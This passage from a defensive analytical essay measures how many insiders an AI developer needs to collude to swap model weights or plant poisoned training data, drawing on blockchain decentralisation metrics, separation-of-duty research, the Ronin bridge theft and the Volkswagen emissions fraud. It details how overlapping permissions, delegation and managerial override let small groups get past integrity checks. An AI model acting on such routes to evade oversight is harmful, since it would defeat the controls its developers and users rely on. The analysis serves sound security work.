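The linear program's result is sometimes too low. For example, a route might need six permissions, each held by a different pair of four employees. Any two people lack the permission that the other two share, so it takes three to complete the route. But the linear program can assign each employee 0.5, which satisfies every condition with a total of only two. The company would then underestimate its threshold and might require an extra signature it did not need, which is a much less serious mistake than overlooking a smaller group that could complete the route.

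| Route | True threshold | Greedy method | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B in the example | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ines, Jonas and Kira | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Four employees who share six permissions | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The true threshold always lies between the two approximations. If they agree, as on route B, they give the exact threshold. Otherwise, an exact search only has to cover the sizes in between, which at Ines's company means testing three pairs.

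### The Nakamoto coefficient

The closest established metric comes from cryptocurrencies. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together without a central authority, and its security depends on how few participants could take control of it. In *Quantifying Decentralization*, Srinivasan and Lee (2017) proposed measuring this with the Nakamoto coefficient. For each essential part of the system, they find the smallest number of participants who together control 51 per cent of it. The coefficient is the lowest of these numbers.

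Srinivasan and Lee took the minimum because attackers can choose the part of a system that is easiest to control. They imagined a blockchain with 1,000 exchanges, where people trade the currency, and ten miners, who add new transactions to the record. An attacker might have to compromise 57 exchanges to control that part of the system, but only three miners to control the other. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, made the exchanges look like the weak point, because it was 0.8 for them and 0.7 for the miners. The developer that adds a fifth signature to route A makes a similar mistake, because it strengthens a part of the system that attackers can avoid.

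Srinivasan and Lee applied the measure to six parts of Bitcoin and Ethereum, including mining, software and ownership. Both systems had a coefficient of one, because most participants in each used the same program, and whoever compromised that program would control the network. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledged that the coefficient depends on which parts an analyst considers essential. An analyst who didn't consider the shared program essential would get a higher coefficient, but adding Ethereum's founder as an essential part would bring it back to one. Collusion thresholds likewise depend on which routes the analyst lists.

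The arithmetic within each part is easier for blockchains. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to measure blockchain decentralisation, defines the coefficient as the smallest *k* for which s₁ + … + sₖ > 0.5, where the s's are the participants' shares. Every unit of mining power counts the same, so a greedy method that adds shares from largest to smallest until the total passes one half always gives the exact answer. This method can fail for a collusion threshold because permissions are not interchangeable, and even a hundred employees who can only add training data cannot approve it.

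In practice, it takes few colluders to disrupt a blockchain. *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022), a report by the security company Trail of Bits for DARPA, the American military research agency, found that four entities were enough to disrupt Bitcoin, even though an estimated 59,000 computers, called nodes, maintained the network. The four were mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power. In other networks the report covers, computers called validators confirm transactions, with influence in proportion to the currency their owners have deposited. Validators with a third of the deposits can halt most of these networks. The figures below are from August 2021.

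| Network | Validators | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 1,041 | 25 |
| Solana | 876 | 19 |
| Ethereum 2.0 | Up to 219,182 | 12 |
| BSC | 21 | 5 |
| Polygon | 100 | 2 |

The number of participants is a poor guide to the number of colluders an attack needs. Polygon had almost five times as many validators as BSC but a lower coefficient. An AI developer's headcount is probably just as poor a guide, because the threshold depends on how the company distributes a few permissions. The blockchain figures are not estimates for AI developers, because an attack on a blockchain can succeed even when everyone can see it, while conspirators at an AI developer also have to get past everyone who might notice the change.

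The result also depends on what the analyst counts. On BSC, seven validators held a third of the deposits, but the cryptocurrency company Binance controlled three of them, so Sultanik and colleagues gave a figure of five. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) counts the cryptographic keys that validators use to sign their votes. In fourteen of the fifteen networks it covers, between 2 and 18 keys are enough to break the guarantee that transactions are final. Breaking Ethereum's guarantee takes 7,682 keys, but one owner can hold many keys, so this does not mean that thousands of people would have to collude. An AI developer should likewise count people, not accounts, so that an engineer with three accounts counts once.

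*Defining Decentralization* (2026) criticizes the Nakamoto coefficient more broadly for taking the system's architecture for granted and ignoring dependencies between participants. The same criticism applies to a nominal threshold, such as the three in the example. Li and colleagues' model assumes that holding one permission never gives someone another.

### Why the number of minimal conspiracies matters

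*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that the Nakamoto coefficient also gives no information about participants outside the smallest group. A collusion threshold has the same limitation. Two companies can have the same threshold even if one has only one group that can change the model and the other has a thousand.

The example developer has two minimal conspiracies, groups that could not complete their route if any member dropped out. One consists of Emil, Farah and Goran, and the other of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Adding Ana to the group on route B does not create a third, because the others could complete the route without her.

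A larger developer might have the same two routes, with ten people holding each permission and nobody holding more than one. Its threshold is also three, but 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different groups of three could complete route B, since any of ten people can supply each permission. Similarly, 10,000 different groups of four could complete route A.

| Size of minimal conspiracy | One holder per permission | Ten holders per permission |
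|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 |

The difference matters to anyone trying to recruit conspirators. At the smaller developer, Farah can close route B by refusing to take part, at least until someone replaces her. At the larger one, a recruiter can approach nine other people who can approve a release, although each approach risks being reported. Having more possible groups also makes it more likely that everyone in at least one of them is willing.

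The developer should report the number of minimal conspiracies separately for each size, because the total can be misleading. Suppose the larger developer adds a fifth signature to route A and authorises ten new people to give it. The 10,000 groups of four are replaced by 100,000 groups of five, so the total rises from 11,000 to 101,000 even though route A has become harder to complete. The threshold stays at three, so only the counts by size show the improvement.

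Researchers already make such lists for some computer networks. In *The Sum of Its Parts*, Florian, Henningsen and colleagues (2020) studied networks like the Stellar payment system, in which each node chooses which other nodes it needs to agree with. They looked for every minimal group of nodes that could halt a network. In one of their examples, most of the seven nodes can tolerate the failure of two others, but one node can stop the whole network by itself. When it fails, a second node can no longer get the agreement it needs, then a third, and the remaining four cannot continue without them.

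The smallest group in this example is a single node, but the full list of 13 minimal groups also includes five pairs and seven groups of three. If the operators made that node perfectly reliable, they would still have to worry about the five pairs, which the minimum size alone does not reveal.

A list can also show whether every attack depends on the same participant. Florian and colleagues found 11 minimal groups, each with three members, that could make the seven-node network accept two conflicting records. The critical node belongs to all 11. An AI developer might discover that one employee, perhaps the only person who can approve releases, belongs to every minimal conspiracy. No group could succeed while that employee remained honest. The employee would also be the obvious target for bribery or blackmail, so the company would have good reason to protect them.

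Finding every minimal group is also NP-hard, but Florian and colleagues did it for daily snapshots of the Stellar network over a year. They reported the smallest, average and largest sizes, and treated all nodes from one organisation as a single participant. Sorting employees into families makes the job easier for a company. The analyst finds each minimal combination of families, then multiplies the numbers of people in those families to count the groups it produces. At the larger developer, one combination of three families produces all 1,000 groups on route B.

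Reducing these numbers makes a company more vulnerable to absences. With only one holder for each permission, the example developer cannot release a model while Farah is ill. Bergé and colleagues describe a general tension between protecting resources and letting people do their jobs. If the developer appointed a deputy for each of the three people on route B, it could keep working through absences, but the number of three-person conspiracies would rise from one to eight, even though the threshold would still be three.

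## How overlapping roles lower the count

At the example developer, swapping the model's weights takes three people. Emil writes to the weight store, Farah approves releases and Goran clears the integrity check. Suppose a faulty model stays online all night because Farah is asleep, and the company responds by giving Emil emergency power to approve releases. Every release still needs a write, an approval and a clearance, but Emil can now supply the first two. He and Goran can therefore complete route B without Farah, which lowers the developer's threshold from three to two.

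If Goran also runs the access system and can grant permissions to any account, including his own, the threshold falls to one. He can give himself access to the weight store and the power to approve releases, then swap the weights and remove both permissions. He can do the same with the four permissions on route A, which runs through the post-training data.

Some overlaps do no harm to the threshold. The table shows the effect of adding each power on its own to the original example.

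| Extra power | Route A | Route B | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Emil can add training data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana, who adds data, can also approve it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emil can approve releases | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Goran can grant any permission | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Emil can add training data, he could take Ana's place on route A, but the group would still need three other people. Letting Ana approve her own data reduces route A to three people, the same number as route B. The number of minimal three-person conspiracies at the developer then rises from one to two.

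An extra signature would not protect the company from Goran, because he could grant himself that permission too. Requiring a second person for every grant would help, as would reporting each grant to someone who would question it and whose reports Goran cannot block. If *m* people can secretly give themselves any permission, no route has a threshold above *m*, however many signatures it requires.

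The analyst has to count the permissions that a group could obtain as well as those it already has. The analyst starts with the group's current permissions, adds everything its members could grant themselves or each other without an outsider noticing, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. This has to cover whole groups because if one employee proposes grants and another approves them, the two can obtain permissions that neither could get alone.

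### Where overlaps come from

Holiday cover is an ordinary source of overlap. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes delegation as letting one user act for another with that other user's access rights. If Farah delegates her approvals to Emil for a two-week holiday, the threshold is two while she is away. Farah does not have to know of any plan to collude. If the delegation has no end date, it may outlast her holiday.

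Banning delegation could make matters worse. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (2003) warns that users who cannot delegate may see security as a hindrance and bypass it. For instance, Farah might leave Emil her password. That would lower the threshold as much as delegation would, but the access records would not show it.

On-call engineers need enough access to repair a failing system at night. The more broadly the company defines that access, the further it can lower the threshold. Emil could have taken the faulty model offline with only a permission to restore the last approved version. That permission would not help him release altered weights, provided he cannot change which version counts as approved, so Route B would still take three people.

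Errors arise when accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. If five engineers share one account, all five hold its permissions, even if the access list names only one of them. An engineer with two accounts can supply both signatures under a rule that asks for two. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, recommend grouping all of a user's accounts so that the system divides duties between people.

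Employees may also keep permissions when they change jobs. Their old manager no longer has a reason to think about their access, and their new manager may not know they have it. Someone who has worked on data, training and release in turn could end up with most of the permissions a route requires. An analyst will find this overlap by counting from the access system's records rather than from job titles.

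### Permissions held at different times

Even accurate access records can mislead an analyst who looks only at current permissions. Bob, the employee in Li and colleagues' example, never held the ordering and payment permissions at the same time, but he could pay for his own order after moving from ordering to payments. The same can happen on route B. Suppose Emil puts altered weights into the store on Monday. By Friday he has moved to Farah's job, and a new colleague, Lena, has taken over his old one.

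| | Writes to the weight store | Approves releases | Clears the integrity check | Threshold of route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Emil | Farah | Goran | 3 |
| Friday | Lena | Emil | Goran | 3 |
| Whole week | Emil, Lena | Farah, Emil | Goran | 2 |

A count on either day gives three, but Emil and Goran can complete the route together. To catch such cases, the analyst can count every permission each employee held between the route's first and last steps. For training data, that period might cover several months.

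This method sometimes gives a figure that is too low, because the order of the steps matters. If Emil had instead moved from approving releases to writing weights, an approval he gave on Monday would not cover weights he changed on Friday, as long as each approval applied only to one exact set of weights. If an approval covered whatever the store contained at release time, he could approve first and swap the weights later.

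Static separation of duty controls which permissions people hold, while history-based separation also records how they use them. As Li and colleagues describe it, an employee may be authorised for every step of a task but can perform only one step on any given order. Bob could then work in both departments but could not pay for his own purchase. Simon and Zurko describe the necessary record as a three-dimensional table of users, actions and targets, where each entry shows whether that user has performed that action on that target.

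For an AI developer, the target would be a particular dataset or set of weights. The system has to recognise it reliably, or Emil could copy the altered weights to a new file and approve them as though he had never touched them. Identifying weights by their hash would prevent this. Somebody outside the group also has to control the record of writes. If Goran can delete the entry for Emil's write, the system can't stop Emil from approving his own work.

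Some systems only stop a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties, because a user can log in with the first role, do half of the task, log out, and finish it with the second role. The rule may limit the damage from an error or a hijacked session, but it does not raise the collusion threshold.

### Mutually exclusive roles

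The usual remedy for overlap is to declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. In the general form that Li and colleagues use, no one may hold *t* or more roles from a set of *m*. They show how this could protect their purchasing company, which wants at least three people involved in each purchase and does not want anyone to pay for goods they could have ordered. Three rules are enough:

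- Nobody may hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles.
- Nobody may hold both the engineering and finance roles.
- Nobody may hold both the quality control and finance roles.

The first rule stops anyone from holding more than one of the roles needed to confirm a delivery, check an invoice and authorise payment, so a purchase takes at least three people. The other two rules keep the roles that can place orders, engineering and quality control, separate from payment. Alice breaks the first rule because she works in both the warehouse and finance. Bob can keep his roles in accounting and quality control.

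The advantage of such rules over a direct count is that they cover future appointments as well as current ones. The company can hire, promote and transfer people, and each purchase will still take at least three people as long as every assignment obeys the rules.

The guarantee depends on which permissions each role contains. Suppose the AI developer creates separate roles for storage, release and integrity, each with one permission on route B, and forbids anyone from holding more than one of them. Route B then takes three people. Later, the developer creates an on-call role that can also approve releases. Emil can hold the storage and on-call roles without breaking any rule, so the threshold is two again.

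Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* describes this kind of leak, in which a user who is barred from a role can sometimes collect the same privileges through other roles. Kuhn's solution is a stricter condition, complete exclusion, under which no privilege of a mutually exclusive role may appear in any other role. He proved that if the company divides a task's privileges among such roles and applies the exclusion rules when it assigns people to them, no single user can complete the task. The on-call role would fail complete exclusion as soon as someone added release approval to it.

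Kuhn also proved that a system with any mutually exclusive roles cannot have a "root" role that includes all the others. Goran's position is still possible, because his role can let him assign the other roles without including them. The exclusion rule would stop him from giving his own account both the storage and release roles at once, but he could still create a second account, hold the roles one after the other, or delete the rule if the access system lets him.

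Exclusion rules are much harder to verify than to apply, because the company has to consider every combination of roles they would permit. With 30 roles, one employee could have more than a billion possible combinations. Li and colleagues prove that verification is coNP-complete using cases in which each permission belongs to three roles and each rule forbids one pair of roles. In these cases, deciding whether one employee could collect every permission without breaking a rule is equivalent to a form of satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds.

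Li and colleagues also use the equivalence to translate the verification problem into a form that satisfiability solvers accept, and these programs work well on many real cases. A company can therefore often check whether its rules are adequate, but it has to repeat the check whenever it changes what a role contains. They warn that rules that were adequate may no longer be after such a change.

### The Ronin bridge theft

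In March 2022, an attacker stole a large amount of cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge because one company had accumulated permissions that were supposed to be divided. The bridge lets users move currency between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain created by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), a withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, and Sky Mavis controlled four.

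Sky Mavis controlled four signing keys, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, controlled another. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so Sky Mavis could still obtain a fifth signature, which was enough to withdraw money.

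Ronin's later account, *Back to Building* (2022), explains that the attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems by compromising one employee after targeted phishing attempts on the staff. The attacker then took control of the company's four validators and used the old permission to get Axie DAO's signature. On 23 March, the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the US dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not notice until 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

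Withdrawing money from the bridge required five keys. Sky Mavis had four, so a withdrawal should have needed at least two organisations, but the forgotten permission reduced that to one. Sky Mavis concluded that outsiders had tricked its employee, and the FBI attributed the attack to the North Korean group Lazarus, so the theft was not collusion. But the same overlap would have helped a dishonest insider with similar access. An AI developer can look for this weakness by asking who could cause the system to produce each approval that a route needs.

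Sky Mavis raised the requirement to eight signatures out of nine. It had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. After the change, withdrawals would stop if any two validators failed, whereas before they could continue with four down.

The company also blamed the small number of validators and planned to increase it to 21, and eventually to more than 100. More validators would help only if independent organisations ran them and the number of required signatures also rose. If five signatures were still enough, someone with five keys could take the money from a network of 100 validators.

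The software that applies a threshold can also fail. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reported that about $11.8 million left the same bridge in August 2024, after an upgrade made it misread how many votes a withdrawal required. The upgrade had gone through the network's governance process. The recipients appeared to be well-meaning hackers, and Ronin was negotiating with them. At an AI developer, an engineer who can change the release system's code might be able to cause the same kind of failure deliberately, so the analyst should treat that power like Goran's.

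### What separation costs

Removing every overlap makes a company fragile. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2009) shows how to specify how many absences an organisation should tolerate. Its policy requires that after any *s* people become unavailable, the rest can still form *d* separate teams of at most *t* people, each team having all the permissions for a task. In the paper's example, five employees share the three permissions needed to release funds, and the work can continue if any two are away. Only three of the five can endorse a payment, so the absence of those three would stop the work. No single employee has all three permissions, so the office tolerates two absences while keeping a collusion threshold of two.

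A higher threshold usually requires more staff. On route B, which has three permissions, a threshold of three means that nobody can hold two of them. To tolerate one absence, the company needs two holders for each permission, or six people. To tolerate *s* absences, it needs 3(*s* + 1) people.

A history-based rule that nobody may take two steps in the same release can reduce this effect. The table compares four ways to staff route B, first with permissions alone and then with this rule.

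| Staffing | People | Threshold, permissions alone | Tolerates any one absence? | Threshold with the rule | Tolerates any one absence with the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder per permission | 3 | 3 | No | 3 | No |
| Each of the three covers for one colleague | 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 | No |
| One deputy who can cover for all three | 4 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| A separate deputy for each | 6 | 3 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

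Without the rule, the single deputy is the worst arrangement, because the deputy could swap the weights alone. With the rule, it needs only four people to provide the same threshold as six and also tolerate an absence. The reduction from six to four depends entirely on the record of who did what, so the company has to protect that record from all four people.

The four-person arrangement has another weakness when a release takes several days. Fong (2018), in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, describes three kinds of resiliency that Wang and Li proposed. Static resiliency covers people who are missing before a short task begins. Decremental resiliency covers a task during which more people drop out and do not return, and dynamic resiliency covers a longer task in which different people may be missing at each step. Suppose Emil is ill on Monday and the deputy writes the weights for him. If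 Emil returns on Tuesday but Farah is ill, the deputy cannot approve the release after writing the weights, so it has to wait. The arrangement therefore has static but not dynamic resiliency to one absence at a time, while six people with separate roles would have both.

Separation also affects how well teams work. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders of AI labs, recommends keeping core language-modelling teams small as companies grow, avoiding information silos, and not separating engineers too much from the people who train models. It estimates that two to four engineers could apply the techniques behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model. A team that small could not fill five separate roles, so a threshold of five would need people from elsewhere in the company.

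A whole team can read the training code and data while only a few members have permission to change them. But this knowledge can also help an insider, particularly one who wants to write poisoned examples that pass the filters. *AI Integrity* recommends dividing the filters among separate teams, which would make such examples harder to write. The division may not be worthwhile if it makes the filters worse, because outsiders could then get harmful text past them more easily. Requiring two people to approve each change to the filters would address tampering while still letting the engineers know about each other's work.

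Simon and Zurko consider strict static separation unrealistic because employees often have legitimate reasons to act in two conflicting roles. They cite a commercial security device whose documentation suggested that small companies could let the same people fill roles that larger ones kept apart. An AI developer could likewise accept overlaps that leave its threshold at the level it wants. Li and colleagues describe checking each proposed change before it takes effect and making it only if the policy still holds. Under a policy that sets the threshold at three, the developer could let Emil add training data but would have to refuse him the general power to approve releases. For holiday cover, it could choose someone with no other permission on the route and set the delegation to expire the day Farah returns.

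Having several people who can do the same job also lets the company choose among them at random. Simon and Zurko credit Clark and Wilson with this suggestion, which makes conspirators rely on chance. If ten people can approve releases and the system picks one at random each time, a group that has recruited one approver has a one-in-ten chance of getting that person. The protection disappears if the group can cancel and resubmit a request until the system picks its recruit, so the system has to keep the first choice or report the cancellations to someone outside the group.

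## How reporting lines and override authority lower the count

In the original arrangement at the example developer, route B takes three people because it needs Emil's write, Farah's approval and Goran's clearance. If all three report to Hana, and she can tell them what to do and replace anyone who refuses, then she is the only one who has to decide to use the route, even though all three still have to act.

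Hana has override authority, which is the power to bypass a check, or to instruct or replace the person who performs it. She may not have an account on any of the three systems, so an analyst who reads only the access records would miss her.

The developer can reduce Hana's power by moving Goran to the security team under Omar, whom she does not control. Hana can still supply the write and the approval, but she now needs Goran or Omar for the clearance, which raises the number of independent deciders to two. But if Petra, the chief executive, can direct both Hana and Omar, she can supply all three permissions, and the number falls back to one.

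| Reporting lines | People who act on route B | Independent deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Emil, Farah and Goran answer to nobody | 3 | 3 |
| All three report to Hana | 3 | 1 |
| Goran moves to Omar's team | 3 | 2 |
| Hana and Omar both report to Petra | 3 | 1 |

### Recounting with a command graph

To apply this to a whole company, the analyst draws a command graph, with a point for each employee and an arrow from anyone who can instruct, appoint, dismiss or set the pay of somebody else to that person. Each employee then gets the permissions of everyone they can reach by following the arrows, as well as their own. In the notation of the earlier count, the expanded set for employee *u* is:

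P\*(*u*) = ⋃ P(*v*), taken over *u* and everyone *u* can reach

The analyst repeats the earlier count with P\* in place of P. Nobody loses a permission in this step, so the new count cannot be higher than the old one.

The organisation chart is only a starting point for the graph. If Omar manages Goran but Hana still decides Goran's bonus, the arrow from Hana to Goran has to stay. If a three-person committee can dismiss Goran only when two members agree, each pair of members gets an arrow to him, but no single member does.

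The analyst also has to consider who can grant permissions alongside the graph. Suppose Yusuf runs the access system and reports to Hana. Moving Goran to Omar's team then achieves nothing, because Hana can tell Yusuf to give Goran's permission to someone else on her team.

A superior's expanded set includes the expanded set of everyone below, so a search for the smallest group can ignore anyone who has a superior outside the group's reach. At a company where one chief executive is above everyone else, only the chief executive remains, and the threshold is one on every route. This will be true of most companies, so the full recount barely distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. A second count that leaves out the chief executive is more informative, giving two for the developer that moved Goran and one for the developer that left him under Hana.

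### What happens when subordinates refuse

The expanded set is an upper bound on a manager's power, and the threshold after the recount is a lower bound, because both assume that everyone obeys and keeps quiet. Farah might instead refuse to approve the altered weights, resign, or report Hana to someone else. The count without the graph assumes that nobody follows an improper order, and it gives three for the same route. The true figure depends on how Emil, Farah and Goran would behave.

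The analyst can narrow this range by asking how long a manager would need to bypass or replace someone who refused. A manager who can skip Farah's approval with an emergency button needs no time. A manager who has to dismiss her and find someone more obedient needs longer, and one who only sets her pay may never get the approval.

Suppose Hana would need one week to replace Farah and two weeks to replace Emil. Omar would need six weeks to replace Goran, because security staff must be vetted. Petra works through her managers and would need twelve weeks to replace either one. Delays along a chain add up, so if Omar and Goran both refused, Petra would need eighteen weeks to get the clearance. The table assumes that everyone outside the group refuses to help but leaves quietly when replaced.

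| Time available | Smallest group | Threshold of route B |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 weeks | Emil, Farah and Goran | 3 |
| 2 to 18 weeks | Hana and Goran | 2 |
| 18 weeks or more | Petra | 1 |

The relevant row depends on how long the plan can wait. Someone who wants to swap the weights of a model due for release on Friday cannot wait for a new approver, but someone who plans to corrupt next year's model can. The company can lengthen the delays. If new approvers had to wait four weeks before signing their first release, Hana would need five weeks to bypass Farah, and the second row would start at five weeks instead of two.

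Replacing people also risks exposure, which the table leaves out. Farah knows why she lost her job, and colleagues may wonder why two people on the same route left within a fortnight, so persuading a reviewer is usually safer for a manager than removing one.

### Tirole's model of side deals

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper for a model Tirole published in 1986, explains when a supervisor will help the person they are supposed to supervise. In the model, an agent does the work, a supervisor observes and reports on it, and a principal employs them both. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can report fewer faults than the sample contained.

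If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, honest supervision costs no more than the engineer's normal wage. The principal pays the engineer a fixed salary, which removes any reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

Hidden payments change this. Suppose a true report would cost the worker $1,000 and the engineer earns the same salary whatever the report says. Any bribe between zero and $1,000 then leaves both better off. In general, the two gain from a side deal whenever a false report raises their combined income, because they can split the increase.

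Paying the engineer at least $1,000 for reporting the fault works if the worker offers the bribe only after the engineer has found something, because hiding the fault no longer raises their combined income. But if they make their deal before the work starts, the engineer can promise to pass the $1,000 to the worker, who then has no reason to avoid faults. A bigger reward would make it profitable for them to produce faulty pieces on purpose. Tirole concluded that in this example the principal cannot get the information at any price and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

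That result depends on the principal having no other information. If the principal can also observe an outcome related to quality, such as how many pieces customers send back, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome. The supervisor then has a reason to press the worker to be careful. But supervisors in the model dislike risk, so the principal has to pay them extra to accept an uncertain income.

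An AI developer mainly wants its reviewers to reveal tampering, and a reward may be enough if it exceeds what the conspirator would pay for silence. Suppose Ben reviews the training data that Ana adds. A reward of $50,000 might outbid Ana if she were an engineer with a grudge, but no salary budget could outbid her if she expected a secretly loyal model to bring her control of the company or a government.

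A conspirator can also offer rewards other than money, and Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be of this kind in practice. If Ana is Ben's manager, she can reward his silence with a promotion, at the company's expense. The model also assumes that the person at the top wants an honest report, so it has no remedy when the chief executive is behind the plan.

Tirole offered some evidence that such alliances form without anyone planning them. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and management had trouble finding out what happened in the workshops. Tirole argued that long relationships make these alliances easier to sustain, and saw this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer could apply the same idea by rotating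 the people who review each team's data.

A reviewer can also collude by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. Such an agreement may be harder to prove than a false report, because a reviewer who never opened the data doesn't know about any tampering and so has nothing to conceal about it. A record of what each reviewer opened, and for how long, would help the company detect this.

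### Management override in financial audits

Financial auditors have dealt with override authority for much longer than AI developers have. The IAASB's fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk at every company, whatever they think of its managers. The standard explains that managers can override controls that otherwise seem to work well, and that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

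The American equivalent, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, describes how managers can use this power to order employees to commit fraud or ask for their help. Several people acting together can also give the auditor false evidence that a control has worked. At the example developer, Farah's signature and Goran's clearance would be such evidence if both had signed on Hana's instructions.

Auditors therefore have to run some tests that do not rely on the company's own controls. The IAASB requires them to examine individual accounting entries, look for bias in management's estimates and ask whether unusual transactions have a business purpose. They also have to vary their tests so that employees cannot predict them. An AI developer's auditor could similarly compare the running model's hash with the approved model's on an unannounced date, without asking Goran whether they match.

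According to the same standard, automated controls can reduce accidental errors, but managers may still override them, sometimes with little or no visible trace. If the developer replaced Goran with a program, the analyst would have to draw arrows to the people who can change the program and from anyone who can give them orders.

These standards instruct auditors and don't estimate how often managers override controls, but they do justify counting override authority at every AI developer, including one whose managers everybody trusts. *AI Integrity* describes the same weakness in AI companies, where senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. It cites Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent.

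### Who knew at Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them falsely appear to meet emissions limits during official tests. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number at about 590,000. The best account of who took part is a statement of facts attached to the department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

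In the statement, Volkswagen admitted that six supervisors and other employees knew that the cars broke the limits and that the software cheated the tests, and hid both facts from regulators and customers. The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015. All six supervisors ranked below the Management Board.

| Supervisor | Position | Period |
|---|---|---|
| B | In charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand | May 2005 to April 2007 |
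| C | The same position | May 2007 to March 2011 |
| A | The same position, then in charge of all development for the brand | October 2011 to September 2015 |
| D | In charge of engine development for the brand | From October 2013 |
| E | Supervisor in quality management and product safety | 2007 to October 2014 |
| F | Supervisor in engine development | 2003 to December 2012 |

Four people ran the brand's engine development in succession, and all four joined the deception, so replacing the head of the department did not end it. Supervisor E reported to the head of quality management, so at least one person in a separate reporting line also knew. The reporting lines would have looked more independent on an organisation chart than they were. Similarly, moving Goran to Omar's team helps only if Goran and Omar would refuse to join Hana.

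It is less clear who merely complied. The statement describes employees acting "at the direction of" supervisors B, C and F, including some at an outside engineering company half-owned by Volkswagen. Some people who followed orders also knew about the scheme. The Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen* includes a plea agreement with James Liang, an engineer who worked in diesel development and helped design the engine. Counting him and the six supervisors, at least seven people knew.

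The number of people Volkswagen disciplined is not enough to settle the question either. By the time of its plea, the company had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more, but the six included people who might only have failed to supervise others. Criminal courts took much longer to assign responsibility. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), the court sentenced Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, to two years and seven months.

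### Whether somebody will object

Volkswagen is a difficult case for the common view that a large staff is a safeguard against company leaders because somebody will object. Supervisor A alone was responsible for about 10,000 employees, yet the deception continued for more than nine years. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that it came to light in September 2015. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in those nine years.

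Most of those 10,000 people could not have objected, because they had no reason to know what the software did. The safeguard depends on how many people understand the plan, and they may be a very small part of the staff. A manager can keep that number low by ordering only a few people to take part and deceiving the rest.

Employees who do understand also need someone to tell. An engineer at Volkswagen who complained to the head of engine development would have been complaining to one of the conspirators. The company had a whistleblower system, which it reorganised after the fraud came out, but any doubts employees raised internally did not end the scheme. The IAASB notes that a whistleblower programme may be only an indirect control, meaning it supports other checks but may not be precise enough to catch a particular fraud.

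The Volkswagen case alone cannot show that objections rarely work. Frauds that an employee stops at the planning stage seldom lead to a trial or a published statement of facts, so most well-documented cases are ones where objections failed or never came. Employees may also be readier to refuse to build a model that secretly serves one executive than to refuse an emissions cheat, because most of them would gain nothing from such a model. Volkswagen's staff acted at least partly for the company's benefit, according to its plea, and some may have thought they were protecting its sales and their own jobs.

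The command graph can help an analyst judge how much weight to give objections. Suppose Farah refuses to approve the altered weights and wants to report the order. If complaints go to someone on Hana's team, Hana can bury the report, and Farah's objection only delays the plan until Hana replaces her. If complaints go to Omar, Hana has to win him over too. If Petra gave the order, she can direct both Hana and Omar, so the report has to reach someone outside the company.

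## People who help without knowing it, and AI agents that act for one person

Farah can object if Hana orders her to approve altered weights, but not if she has never heard of the plan. Suppose Farah approves any release that has passed Goran's integrity check, because checking weights is his job. If Emil swaps the weights and Goran clears them, Farah will approve the release in good faith. Route B still needs three people to act, but only Emil and Goran have to know about the plan, so its threshold is two.

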